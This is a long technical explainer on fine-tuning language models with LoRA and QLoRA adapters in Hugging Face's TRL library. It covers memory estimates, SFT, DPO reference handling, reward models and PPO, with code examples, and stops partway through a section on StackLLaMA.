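# Training language models with adapters in Hugging Face TRL: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward models and PPO

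## What happens when a TRL trainer is given a PEFT configuration?

TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning) is an open-source Python library for training language models after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The company Hugging Face maintains it. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the post announcing the first stable version, TRL covers more than 75 training methods and gets about 3 million downloads a month. Its main methods are available as trainers, Python classes that train a given model on a given dataset. According to the package's description page, Hugging Face's *TRL*, each trainer is a thin layer over the general-purpose trainer in Transformers, the company's library of models.

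PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning and is also the name of another Hugging Face library. The method adds a small set of new weights, called an adapter, to an existing model, called the base model, and trains only the adapter. When a TRL trainer receives a PEFT configuration through its `peft_config` argument, it adds an adapter to the model and freezes the base model's weights. It then runs the same kind of training on the same data and saves the adapter in a file of a few megabytes instead of saving a new copy of the model.

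Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict the text of example answers. A reward model gives each answer a single score and is trained on pairs of answers with the better one marked. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm used in classical reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, and a reward model scores them. PPO then shifts the policy toward higher scores, while a penalty keeps it close to a fixed reference policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses a reference policy, but it trains the policy directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. TRL has stable trainers for SFT, reward models and DPO, but keeps PPO in an experimental part of the library where anything may change between releases. SFT is the simplest of these methods, so `SFTTrainer`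 is the best example for seeing how an adapter works.

### What LoRA adds to a weight matrix

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Each matrix W turns an input vector x into an output Wx, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving W alone and adding a correction made from two thin matrices, A and B:

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

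If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k. The user picks a small rank r and the constant α, which sets the correction's strength. BA has the same shape as W, but it can change what W does only along r directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a model needs for a new task is mostly of this restricted kind. On GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices 12,288 wide.

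For a d by k matrix, LoRA at rank r trains r(d + k) weights. A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models of about 7 billion parameters, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, LoRA trains 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072, or one for every 128 in the original. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the same formula and uses rank 8 at this width, which halves the number of trainable weights.

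The formula also reproduces the parameter counts that PEFT prints. In Hugging Face's *Quicktour* of the library, a rank-8 adapter on the query matrices of Llama 3.2 1B has 524,288 trainable parameters, or 0.04% of the total. The model has 16 layers, each with a 2048 by 2048 query matrix, so the formula gives 16 × 8 × (2048 + 2048) = 524,288.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the model with its adapter initially behaves exactly like the base model. If both matrices started at zero, the adapter would never change, because the gradient for each matrix contains the other as a factor and both gradients would be zero. With a random A, B can change at the first step, and A can change once B is no longer zero. PEFT uses this scheme by default, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA* reference page, though it draws A from a different random distribution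 than the original paper did.

### Where the memory goes

An adapter saves memory mainly by reducing what the optimizer has to store. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, at four bytes each. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL* calculates the memory needed for the smallest of Meta's original LLaMA models, which has 7 billion parameters. Each weight takes two bytes in the 16-bit format bf16 and Adam's averages take eight more, for a total of (2 + 8) × 7 billion bytes, or 70 GB. Stored in 8 bits, the same weights take 7 GB, and Adam stores nothing for them if they stay frozen. Hugging Face's rule of thumb for a whole LoRA run on an 8-bit base model is 1.2 to 1.4 GB per billion parameters, or 8.4 to 9.8 GB for this model.

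The 70 GB figure is too low for a real run because it leaves out the gradients and the activations (the intermediate results that the backward pass needs). In bf16, the gradients alone add two bytes per parameter, or 14 GB, which brings the total to 84 GB, more than the 80 GB A100 that the guide assumes can hold. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA takes more than 780 GB. That works out to 12 bytes per parameter, which matches the guide's ten plus two for the gradients.

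The rule of thumb for 8-bit LoRA includes some memory for activations, but this part of the estimate is unreliable because activations grow with batch size and text length, while the rest of the memory use stays constant. Dettmers and colleagues measured what used memory when training a 7B model with a batch size of one. The 4-bit base model took 5,048 MB and the LoRA weights 26 MB. Gradients with respect to the layers' inputs took 567 MB, or 18 MB per sequence with gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed. Lowering the LoRA rank therefore saves little memory, but shortening the texts can help. TRL turns checkpointing on by default, but its default batch of 8 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens can contain 16 times as much text per step as one sequence of 512 tokens.

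### SFTTrainer from loading to saving

A complete run can be as short as this, once the dataset exists:

```python
trainer = SFTTrainer(
    model="meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-hf",
    args=SFTConfig(output_dir="my-adapter", max_length=512),
    train_dataset=dataset,
    quantization_config=BitsAndBytesConfig(
        load_in_4bit=True,
        bnb_4bit_use_double_quant=True,
        bnb_4bit_compute_dtype=torch.bfloat16,
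        bnb_4bit_quant_type="nf4",
    ),
    peft_config=LoraConfig(
        r=16, lora_alpha=32,
        target_modules="all-linear", task_type="CAUSAL_LM",
    ),
)
trainer.train()
trainer.save_model("my-adapter")
```

The trainer first loads the model, here by its name on the Hub, Hugging Face's model-sharing site. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* reference for version 1.12, the weights load in 32-bit precision unless the user sets a data type in `model_init_kwargs`. An unquantized 7B base model then takes 28 GB before training starts, even if its weights are frozen. Loading it in bf16 halves that.

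Quantization, which means storing weights in fewer bits, happens during loading if the user has passed a `quantization_config`. The trainer ignores this argument when `model` is an object already in memory, so users who load the model themselves also have to quantize it themselves. They then call PEFT's `prepare_model_for_kbit_training` before adding LoRA, as Hugging Face's *Bitsandbytes documentation* describes (bitsandbytes is the library that does the quantizing). The same `BitsAndBytesConfig` object can also load models in 8 bits, as an example on Hugging Face's *Training customization* page for TRL shows.

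The trainer then wraps the model using PEFT, which finds the layers whose names match the configuration and replaces each with a LoRA layer containing the original matrix, now frozen, and new matrices A and B. PEFT modifies the model in place to save memory, so a base model object that the user loaded and passed to the trainer will also contain the LoRA layers afterwards.

The training loss is the same next-token prediction loss used without an adapter, computed only over the completion if the dataset separates prompts from completions. Gradients still have to pass back through the frozen matrices to reach the adapters in earlier layers, so the large model does most of its usual computation at every step, but the optimizer updates only the A and B matrices. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 at 43.1 tokens per second per GPU with LoRA, against 32.5 with full fine-tuning, a much smaller improvement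 than the saving in optimizer memory.

The trainer saves only the adapter. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide for Transformers, a checkpoint holds the trained weights in `adapter_model.safetensors` and the settings in `adapter_config.json`, but not the base model. For OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, the Hugging Face quicktour lists an adapter file of about 6 MB, compared with about 700 MB for the full weights. Hu and colleagues cut a GPT-3 checkpoint from 350 GB to 35 MB by using adapters of rank 4 on the query and value matrices. Storing a hundred specialized versions of the model would take 354 GB instead of 35 TB.

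### Flags, an argument, or a wrapped model

Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration*, the TRL guide to adapters, describes three ways to add an adapter to a model. The first is to use the command-line flag `--use_peft`, with further flags for settings such as the rank. This needs no code but supports only LoRA and its close variants. The second is to pass `peft_config` to the trainer in Python, as in the example above. Hugging Face recommends this for most purposes, and it also accepts other PEFT methods. The third is to call PEFT's `get_peft_model` first and pass the resulting model to the trainer. This suits unusual architectures, or anyone who wants to inspect the wrapped model before training.

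If the model already has an adapter, the user should omit `peft_config`. The same applies when continuing to train an adapter from an earlier run. The user loads it with `AutoPeftModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained` and `is_trainable=True`, then passes the resulting model to the trainer. Without `is_trainable=True`, PEFT loads the adapter for inference only and freezes its weights along with the base model's.

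`peft_config` also accepts prompt tuning, which learns a few artificial tokens, typically 8 to 20, that go before each input, and leaves the model's matrices unchanged. For a model 4,096 wide, eight such tokens add 32,768 trainable parameters, a quarter of what rank-16 LoRA adds for a single 4,096-wide square matrix. An early TRL page, Hugging Face's *Examples of using peft with trl to finetune 8-bit models*, lists prompt tuning as unsupported, but it is out of date on this point, since the current guide includes a worked example with `SFTTrainer`.

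### The settings that matter in LoraConfig

`LoraConfig` is the PEFT configuration for LoRA. Its fields `r` and `lora_alpha` are the r and α of the formula, and their ratio, α/r, scales the adapter's update to the model. This ratio varies more than one might expect among apparent defaults. An older version of Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* lists 8 for both fields, and Tessl's *lora methods*, a third-party listing, shows the same values for PEFT 0.17. TRL's command-line flags have their own defaults.

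| Where the values come from | r | lora_alpha | Dropout | α/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `LoraConfig()` with nothing set | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| TRL's command-line flags | 16 | 32 | 0.05 | 2 |
| SFT examples in TRL's adapter guide | 32 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Dropout randomly blanks some of the adapter's inputs during training, to discourage memorizing. The same adapter guide advises an alpha of about twice the rank, but its own SFT examples don't follow this advice. For identical A and B, the correction differs in strength by a factor of four between the flags and those examples. According to Hu and colleagues, changing alpha with Adam is roughly the same as changing the learning rate, so the mismatch is unlikely to make a run fail. But two people who both "used the defaults" may have trained quite different adapters, so recording the values is safer. The `use_rslora` option divides alpha by the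 square root of r instead of r, so the correction shrinks more slowly as the rank increases.

`target_modules` sets which matrices get an adapter. For common architectures such as Llama, PEFT adapts the query and value matrices of the attention layers by default, and `"all-linear"` extends this to the other linear layers of the transformer. For a 7B LLaMA at rank 16, the default gives about 8.4 million trainable parameters and `"all-linear"` about 40 million, both under 1% of the model. In experiments by Dettmers and colleagues, the choice of matrices affected quality more than the rank did, and adapters on all linear layers were needed to match full fine-tuning.

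`task_type` specifies what the model is for. `CAUSAL_LM` is for models that generate text, and `SEQ_CLS` is for models that output a score or a class, such as reward models. The setting is optional, but it helps PEFT save any extra layers the task needs and warn about combinations that will not work.

`modules_to_save` lists parts of the model to train in full alongside the adapter and save with it. These are usually the token embedding table and the output layer, for instance after the user has added new tokens to the vocabulary. Listing even one of them can increase the saved file from megabytes to hundreds of megabytes. The output layer of Llama 2 7B has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, about 131 million, which is more than fifteen times as many as the whole default adapter has at rank 16.

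### QLoRA, and whether a 70B model fits on one consumer card

Ordinary training does not work on 4-bit weights. Each weight can take only 16 values, and gradient descent updates are almost always too small to move it from one value to the next. QLoRA, introduced by Dettmers and colleagues, therefore keeps the 4-bit weights frozen and trains 16-bit LoRA matrices added to the model. When the model needs a frozen matrix, the software expands it to bf16 for the multiplication but keeps the stored version in 4-bit.

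Three techniques make this work on small hardware. NormalFloat (NF4), the 4-bit format, spaces its 16 values to suit numbers that follow a bell curve, as trained weights mostly do. Every block of 64 weights also needs a scaling constant, which in 32 bits would add half a bit per weight. Double quantization compresses these constants, which reduces the overhead to 0.127 bits per weight and saves about 3 GB on a 65B model. Paged optimizers move Adam's data to the computer's main memory when a long text causes a spike in GPU memory use. In TRL, the first two are separate settings of `BitsAndBytesConfig`, as in the code above, and `load_in_4bit=True` alone does not specify them. The paged optimizer is set in the training arguments.

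Llama-70B's 4-bit weights don't fit in the 24 GB of memory on a consumer card like Nvidia's RTX 4090, although Hugging Face's TRL guide says QLoRA makes it possible to fine-tune models of that size on a single consumer GPU. At half a byte each, 70 billion weights take 35 GB, not counting the scaling constants or the parts of the model that stay in higher precision. Dettmers and colleagues list their 4-bit 65B model at 41 GB, where half a byte per weight would give 32.5 GB. At the same rate, a 70B model needs about 44 GB before any training memory.

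People who have trained models of this size report the same thing. The QLoRA paper's 65B run used a 48 GB professional card, and on a 24 GB card even a 33B model did not quite fit without paging, at a batch size of one and 512 tokens. *You can now train a 70b language model at home* (2024), by the research company Answer.AI, describes training a 70B model on two 24 GB gaming cards, using software that splits the model between them and moves idle weights to main memory. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* has a recipe for training a 70B Llama with TRL and QLoRA on two 40 GB GPUs. The sentence in the TRL guide is wrong for the setup that the guide describes. One 24 GB consumer card can handle QLoRA on models up to roughly 30 billion parameters, with short texts.

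### Loading and merging

An adapter modifies a particular base model and is useless without it, so `adapter_config.json` records the base model's name. When `from_pretrained` in Transformers finds this file, it loads the base model and then adds the adapter. The user can also load the base model separately and then call `PeftModel.from_pretrained`. One base model can have several named adapters, and code can switch between them or turn them all off. TRL can turn them off to use the original model as a reference policy without storing a second copy.

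The method `merge_and_unload` merges the adapter into the model by adding (α/r)BA to each W and discarding A and B. The result is an ordinary model that runs without the PEFT library. A merged LoRA adds no delay, whereas earlier kinds of adapter put extra layers into the model, which Hu and colleagues found could slow a single short request to GPT-2 medium by 20 to 30%. However, the merged model has to be saved as a full-size file, and adapters can no longer be switched easily. In the LLaMA guide, Hugging Face merges the SFT adapter into the model before training it further with other objectives, so that each new stage starts from a single plain base.

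Merging a QLoRA adapter directly into its 4-bit base model can erase part of what the adapter learned, because each weight must be rounded back to one of 16 possible values after the fine 16-bit correction is added. TRL's page on DPO, as a user quotes it in the forum thread *Do I need to dequantization before merging the qlora*, recommends converting the base model to higher precision before merging. The merged model then takes up about four times the space of the 4-bit base, unless the user quantizes it again and accepts the rounding then.

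## How can one model serve as both the policy and its own reference?

A reward model is only an estimate of what people prefer, fitted to a limited number of comparisons, and it gives some bad answers high scores. A policy trained on the score alone tends to drift toward those answers. RLHF therefore subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the SFT model as it was before this stage of training. For a prompt x and an answer y, PPO trains on the reward

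R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π_θ(y | x) is the probability of the answer under the policy with its current weights θ, π_ref(y | x) is the probability of the same answer under the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log-ratio over answers the policy generates is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the penalty is called a KL penalty.

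Suppose an answer scores 2.0 and has a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −50 under the reference. The log-ratio is 10, so the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the reference to write this answer. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 1.0, half the score. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) used a coefficient of 0.005 to train summarization models, which would make the penalty here only 0.05.

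The trainer needs the reference model's probabilities for every answer, although the reference's weights never change. An adapter lets the trainer get these probabilities without keeping a second full model in memory, provided that the model under the adapter is the right reference.

### The DPO loss

DPO uses the same kind of reference without a reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2023, started from the policy that maximizes the average of R. That policy has a known form: multiply the reference's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r gives

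r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. The policy's own log-ratio, times β, can therefore stand in for the reward model's score, and pairs of answers can train it directly. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page gives the resulting loss:

L(θ) = −E [ log σ( β ( log [π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] ) ) ]

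The preferred answer is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. In the page's toy example, the prompt is "The sky is", and "blue" is preferred to "green". E is the average over the dataset. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, here the modelled probability that a person would prefer y⁺.

TRL sets β to 0.1 by default. A higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference, because a smaller gap between the two log-ratios produces the same loss. A gap of 7 at β = 0.1 gives the same loss as a gap of 1.4 at β = 0.5.

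### Running the same batch twice

The trainer gets the reference's probabilities from the same model by turning the adapter off. PEFT's `disable_adapter()` method turns it off for the length of a code block, then back on. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* page describes the same approach for DPO in torchtune, another fine-tuning library, which uses the model with its adapter as the policy and without it as the reference.

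The core of a DPO step then looks like this, where `answer_logps` is a function that runs the model and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer:

```python
logps = answer_logps(model, batch)            # adapter on: policy

with torch.no_grad(), model.disable_adapter():
    ref_logps = answer_logps(model, batch)    # adapter off: reference
```

The batch contains the preferred answers followed by the rejected ones, so each call scores both. The log-probability sums exclude prompt tokens. The call with the adapter on keeps the intermediate results needed for gradients, while the call with it off runs under `no_grad`, which discards them because the reference isn't trained. The trainer subtracts one set of log-probabilities from the other, computes the loss, and updates the adapter.

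For a 7B model in 16 bits, this avoids a second copy of the weights, which would take 14 GB (7 billion × 2 bytes). With a 4-bit base, it saves about 5 GB, based on the size Dettmers and colleagues measured. Hugging Face also shows how to load a separate reference in 8 bits, which would take about 7 GB, but rounding the weights makes the reference differ slightly from the policy's starting point.

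To serve as its own reference, the model must run a second forward pass on every batch. A separate reference model would need that pass too, but with several GPUs it could run at the same time as the policy. With gradient checkpointing, a LoRA step already takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes: the forward pass, its recomputation, and the backward pass through the frozen matrices. The reference pass adds about a third to that.

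Users have sometimes kept the second model out of habit. In the GitHub thread *ref_model not needed in Fine_tune_a_Mistral_7b_model_with_DPO.ipynb*, one person reports that `DPOTrainer` stopped with an error when given both an adapter and a separate reference model. Another found that leaving the reference out solved a memory problem on Google Colab.

### Sharing only part of the network

The trlX library, built for RLHF on large models, avoids a full second copy of the model in another way. Its "hydra" design freezes the lower layers of the network and trains all the weights in the upper ones. The policy, the reference and the value network (which PPO uses to predict rewards) share the frozen layers, and only the upper layers exist in more than one version.

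Havrilla and colleagues tested this on a simple task, training models of up to 20 billion parameters to write text with positive sentiment. They could freeze about half the layers without lowering the highest reward reached, which saved nearly 50% of the memory for the larger models. Freezing all but two layers reduced the reward, and more so for larger models.

If half the layers of a 7B model in 16 bits are frozen, the reference still needs its own copy of the trainable upper half, which takes about 7 GB. Adam's averages for those 3.5 billion trainable weights take another 28 GB, compared with about 0.3 GB for a rank-16 adapter on all linear layers. In the same experiments, LoRA cut memory use to a third for a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

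Hydra is faster, though, because the lower layers produce the same output for the policy and the reference. The software can compute that output once and run only the upper layers twice. This isn't possible with an adapter in every layer, because the two computations then differ from the first layer onward. The two methods can also be combined. For one 20-billion-parameter model, Havrilla and colleagues put LoRA adapters in the last 8 layers only.

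### What the first loss should be

A new LoRA adapter changes nothing until its first update, so the policy gives every answer the same probability as the reference does. Both log-ratios are 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the DPO loss starts at −log 0.5 = log 2, about 0.693. This holds for every pair of answers and every value of β.

Suppose that after some training the preferred answer's log-probability has gone from −40 to −41 and the rejected answer's from −42 to −50. The log-ratios are −1 and −8, a difference of 7. With β at 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.7), or about 0.403. The loss has fallen even though the preferred answer has become less likely, because the rejected answer's probability has dropped much more. According to Hugging Face, DPO typically works more by suppressing rejected answers than by making preferred ones likelier. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that the model has become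 more likely to write the preferred answers in the dataset.

### When the adapter already contains the SFT training

DPO usually follows SFT, and the SFT model is often a base model with a trained adapter. If DPO continues to train that same adapter, switching it off removes the SFT training as well. The reference is then the base model, when it should be the SFT model.

Say that SFT has raised the log-probability of a preferred answer by 10 and that of the rejected answer by 5. Before DPO has changed anything, the formula gives

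−log σ(0.1 × (10 − 5)) = −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.474

With the right reference, the loss would be 0.693. The run produces no error, and its first logged figures look like progress because this pair already has a reward margin of 0.5 and counts as correctly ranked.

The wrong reference also changes the weight of each pair. The gradient for a pair is proportional to σ(−βm), where m is the difference between its log-ratios. With the right reference, this factor starts at 0.5 for all pairs. In the example, it starts at 0.378. If SFT had favored the rejected answer by the same amount, the factor would start at 0.622 and the loss at 0.974, giving that pair about 65% more weight in the first update than the example pair.

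Giving more weight to pairs that the SFT model ranks wrongly might not do much harm by itself. The larger problem is that the loss has the wrong optimum. By the derivation above, the optimum is the reference with each answer's probability adjusted for its reward, so if the reference is the pretrained model, the optimum is an adjusted pretrained model. The reference then no longer helps preserve what SFT taught outside the preference pairs, such as a format or when to stop writing. The damage depends on how far SFT had moved the model.

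### Three remedies from 2024

The 2024 version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page, for TRL 0.9.4, describes three ways to get the right reference model after SFT with LoRA or QLoRA. The sizes below are estimates for a 7B model with a rank-16 adapter on all linear layers. The adapter has about 40 million weights, which take up 160 MB in 32-bit precision.

| Method | Extra memory, 16-bit base | Extra memory, 4-bit base |
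|---|---|---|
| Load two full models, each with the SFT adapter | 14 GB | 5 GB |
| Merge the SFT adapter, then add a new one | None | None if quantized again, otherwise 9 GB |
| Load the SFT adapter twice under different names | 0.16 GB | 0.16 GB |

Hugging Face says that loading two full models works but is very inefficient. Merging the SFT adapter into the base model makes the SFT model the new base, so turning off the new adapter gives the correct reference model. Merging is the simplest solution when the base is 16-bit.

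With a 4-bit base, the merge should happen in higher precision. The user can then train on the unquantized model, which takes about 14 GB instead of 5, or quantize it again and accept the rounding. After requantizing, the policy and the reference still start out identical because both use the rounded weights, so the first loss is still 0.693. But both differ slightly from the SFT model that the user trained and perhaps evaluated. This difference doesn't show up in the loss, so the requantized model is worth evaluating before starting DPO.

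Loading the adapter twice avoids the rounding. The user loads the SFT adapter once as `"train"`, with `is_trainable=True`, and again as `"reference"`, then sets `model_adapter_name` and `ref_adapter_name` in `DPOConfig` to those names. For the reference pass, the trainer switches to the frozen adapter instead of turning adapters off. The quantized base stays unchanged, and the only extra memory is for the second adapter. For QLoRA, this is the best of the three options.

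### What DPOTrainer does now

Shortly before release 0.29, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page still included the two adapter-name settings and all three remedies. The August 2026 version includes neither the remedies nor the settings, which are also missing from its full list of `DPOConfig` arguments. A script written from the 2024 instructions should therefore fail on a current version with an unexpected-argument error.

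A simpler rule has replaced them. If the user passes no `ref_model`, the reference is the initial policy, which Hugging Face defines as the model's state before DPO training starts. An example on the same page continues training an existing adapter without passing a reference. By that definition, the reference there is the base model with its trained adapter, which is correct, and the user no longer has to set this up by hand.

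Hugging Face does not explain how the trainer preserves that state. Turning the adapter off can't be enough, since that would expose the pretrained model. The most likely method is a frozen copy of the starting adapter, which would automate the old trick of loading it twice, but the documentation does not confirm this. Fortunately, a user can check the result without knowing the method:

```python
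model = AutoPeftModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "my-adapter", is_trainable=True
)
trainer = DPOTrainer(
    model=model,
    args=DPOConfig(
        output_dir="my-dpo-adapter",
        learning_rate=1e-5,
        logging_first_step=True,
    ),
    train_dataset=preference_data,
)
trainer.train()
```

With the default loss, the first logged loss should be about 0.693, and `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected` should both be about 0. The rewards are a better test than the loss, because a wrong reference could by chance give an average loss near 0.693. If the rewards are clearly different from 0, the trainer is using some other model as the reference. The user can then merge the SFT adapter in 16 bits and start a new adapter, or pass an explicit `ref_model`, which the trainer uses as given.

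The learning rate in the example also matters because `DPOConfig` defaults to 1e-6, while Hugging Face suggests about 1e-5 for adapters. Adding a `peft_config` to a working script but keeping the default rate therefore means training at a tenth of the suggested value. An older version of the TRL adapter guide suggests 5e-6 for DPO with LoRA, so 1e-5 is only a starting point.

Custom losses also need care. Hugging Face's example of a modified DPO loss calls `self.ref_model` to get the reference's output. An adapter run without a separate reference model has no `self.ref_model` to call, so the code would have to switch adapters there instead.

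### Moving the reference, or computing it in advance

Some variants of DPO update the reference toward the policy during training. With `sync_ref_model=True`, TRL updates the reference every 512 steps by default, to a mixture of 60% of the policy's current weights and 40% of the reference's old ones. TRL doesn't support this for PEFT models that have no separate reference model.

If the shared base weights are W and the adapter adds a correction D, the reference is W and the policy is W + D. An update that mixes 60% of the policy with 40% of the old reference should give a new reference of 0.6(W + D) + 0.4W = W + 0.6D. But the new reference can only be stored in the base model, which the policy also uses, so the update would change the policy from W + D to W + 1.6D. With a 4-bit base, the new weights would also have to be rounded at every update.

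A frozen copy of the adapter would not make this easy either, because the correction is a product of two matrices, and mixing each matrix separately does not give the same result as mixing the products.

The opposite approach is to run the reference over the whole dataset only once. With `precompute_ref_log_probs=True`, the trainer does this before training and records the reference's log-probabilities. The standard loss needs only two numbers per pair, so 100,000 pairs take less than a megabyte at four bytes per number.

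For full fine-tuning, precomputing removes the second model from memory during training, which saves 14 GB in the 7B example. An adapter run already avoids using most of that memory, so precomputing mainly saves time. TRL trains for three epochs (passes through the data) by default, and precomputing reduces three reference passes per example to one. That single pass can also use larger batches, because it needs no gradients. Precomputing saves little time if training lasts only one epoch.

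Precomputing does not work with streamed datasets, with a reference that changes during training, or with the Liger kernel, an optional set of faster GPU routines. It also doesn't correct a wrong reference. If the adapter is off when it should be on, the trainer stores the pretrained model's log-probabilities and uses them for the whole run.

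## How do adapters work in reward modelling and PPO, and what did the 2023 demonstrations show?

On March 9, 2023, Hugging Face published a post titled *Fine-tuning 20B LLMs with RLHF on a 24GB consumer GPU*. In the release notes for TRL v0.4.0, which added PEFT support, the company also claimed that this was possible with GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model whose weights take 40 GB in bf16.

Loading the weights in 8 bits cut them to 20 GB, which still left no room for a separate reference model. PPO therefore trained a single LoRA adapter and switched it off to get the reference model's probabilities, according to *LLMs Fine-tuning 学习笔记(一)*, a reader's notes on the post.

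Everything else had to fit in the remaining 4 GB or so. The adapter takes up little of that space. GPT-NeoX-20B has 44 layers, each with a 6,144 by 18,432 matrix that produces the queries, keys and values together. A rank-16 adapter on those matrices has 44 × 16 × (6,144 + 18,432), or about 17.3 million, weights. Together with their gradients and Adam's averages, all in 32 bits, these weights take about 0.28 GB. Activations are the tighter limit. Hugging Face's rule of thumb for 8-bit LoRA gives 24 to 28 GB for this model, so the run barely fits, and only with small batches of short texts.

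The reward classifier also used very little memory. According to Hugging Face's *Examples of using peft and trl to finetune 8-bit models*, the script trained the model to write positive film reviews, and the collection's scripts take their reward from a sentiment classifier such as `distilbert-imdb`. DistilBERT has about 66 million parameters, while a reward model as large as the policy would have needed another 20 GB. The classifier had learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and nobody had compared the policy's answers. The demonstration therefore showed that PPO on a 20B policy could fit on a 24 GB card, but it was a weak test of learning from human preferences.

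### What PPO does with a score

A reward model or classifier scores a whole answer, but PPO has to raise or lower the probability of each token. PPO therefore also needs a prediction of the remaining reward at every token.

In the 2023 demonstrations, a value head made this prediction. It is a small layer on top of the policy that turns the model's internal vector at each token into one number. If that vector has 4,096 entries, the value head has about 4,100 weights. PPO computes each token's advantage, A, from the difference between the reward the answer earned and the reward the value head predicted. It then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

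The trainer can use the same answers for several updates, during which the policy moves away from the version that wrote them. PPO limits this by maximizing the average over tokens of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the answer was generated. Suppose a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.20 and now has 0.26, so ρ is 1.3. With ε at 0.2, the value in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page, the objective stops rising once ρ reaches 1.2, so this token no longer contributes to the policy gradient. Hugging Face advises checking that the logged average of ρ, `val/ratio`, stays near 1.

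Clipping compares the current policy with the policy at the start of the current batch, a few updates earlier, whereas the KL penalty always measures drift from the fixed reference.

### A reward model with an adapter

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. The normal output layer gives a number to every token in the vocabulary. A scoring head replaces it and turns the vector at the end of the answer into a single number. According to Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* page, `RewardTrainer` loads the model in its sequence-classification form and sets the number of labels to 1.

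The trainer scores both answers in a pair and computes

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

This is the DPO loss with the scoring head's outputs in place of the scaled log-ratios. If the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss is 0.371. If the scores are swapped, the loss rises to 1.171 and the size of the gradient rises from 0.31 to 0.69.

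The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. Adding 100 to every score can affect PPO, however, because every answer can score higher than the value head predicts until the value head learns the offset. The `center_rewards_coefficient` setting adds a term to the reward model's loss that pulls scores toward zero. Hugging Face recommends 0.01, but the term is off by default.

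With an adapter, a reward model run can look like this:

```python
trainer = RewardTrainer(
    model="my-sft-model",
    args=RewardConfig(output_dir="my-reward-adapter", learning_rate=1e-3),
    train_dataset=preference_data,
    peft_config=LoraConfig(
        task_type="SEQ_CLS", r=8, lora_alpha=32,
        modules_to_save=["score"],
    ),
)
trainer.train()
```

The learning rate is ten times the trainer's default, as Hugging Face suggests for adapters. The trainer drops any pair in which either answer is longer than 1,024 tokens, unless the user raises `max_length`. This could remove much of a dataset with long answers.

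### Why the scoring head has to be saved

A model trained to generate text has no scoring head, so Transformers creates one with random weights. Unless configured otherwise, PEFT freezes everything outside the adapter, including this head. Training might still appear to work, because the adapter can learn to produce vectors that suit a random head. But the saved adapter would not include the head, so the next program to load the model would create a different random one, and the scores would be meaningless.

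There are two ways to prevent this. The first is to set `task_type="SEQ_CLS"`. PEFT uses the task type to choose a class for the wrapped model, as the source code quoted in the forum thread *Task_type parameter of LoraConfig* shows. The class for sequence classification trains and saves the head automatically. An older page of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* relies on this setting alone. The second is to list the head in `modules_to_save`. The current `RewardTrainer` page does this and leaves out the task type. Hugging Face says listing the head is important when the base model doesn't already have a scoring head.

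Setting both, as in the code above, does no harm and protects against forgetting one of them. PEFT trains the head in full instead of adding LoRA to it, but for a 7B LLaMA this adds only 4,096 weights, or 16 KB in the saved file. The head is named `score` in Llama and Qwen models and `classifier` in BERT-type models.

The current page's example of how to continue training a reward adapter uses the wrong class. It loads the adapter with `AutoPeftModelForCausalLM`, which builds a text-generating model, but according to the same page, the model must be a sequence-classification model. The correct class is `AutoPeftModelForSequenceClassification`, with `num_labels=1` and `is_trainable=True`. The example also trains on Capybara, a dataset that Hugging Face uses elsewhere for SFT, so the code was probably carried over from the SFT page.

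### StackLLaMA, the full pipeline

On April 5, 2023, a month after the 20B post, Hugging Face published *StackLlama*, a guide to training the 7B LLaMA model with all three stages of RLHF. The data came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Users vote on answers, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted, so the data already contained human judgments. Hugging Face took at most ten pairs of answers per question to keep popular questions from dominating.

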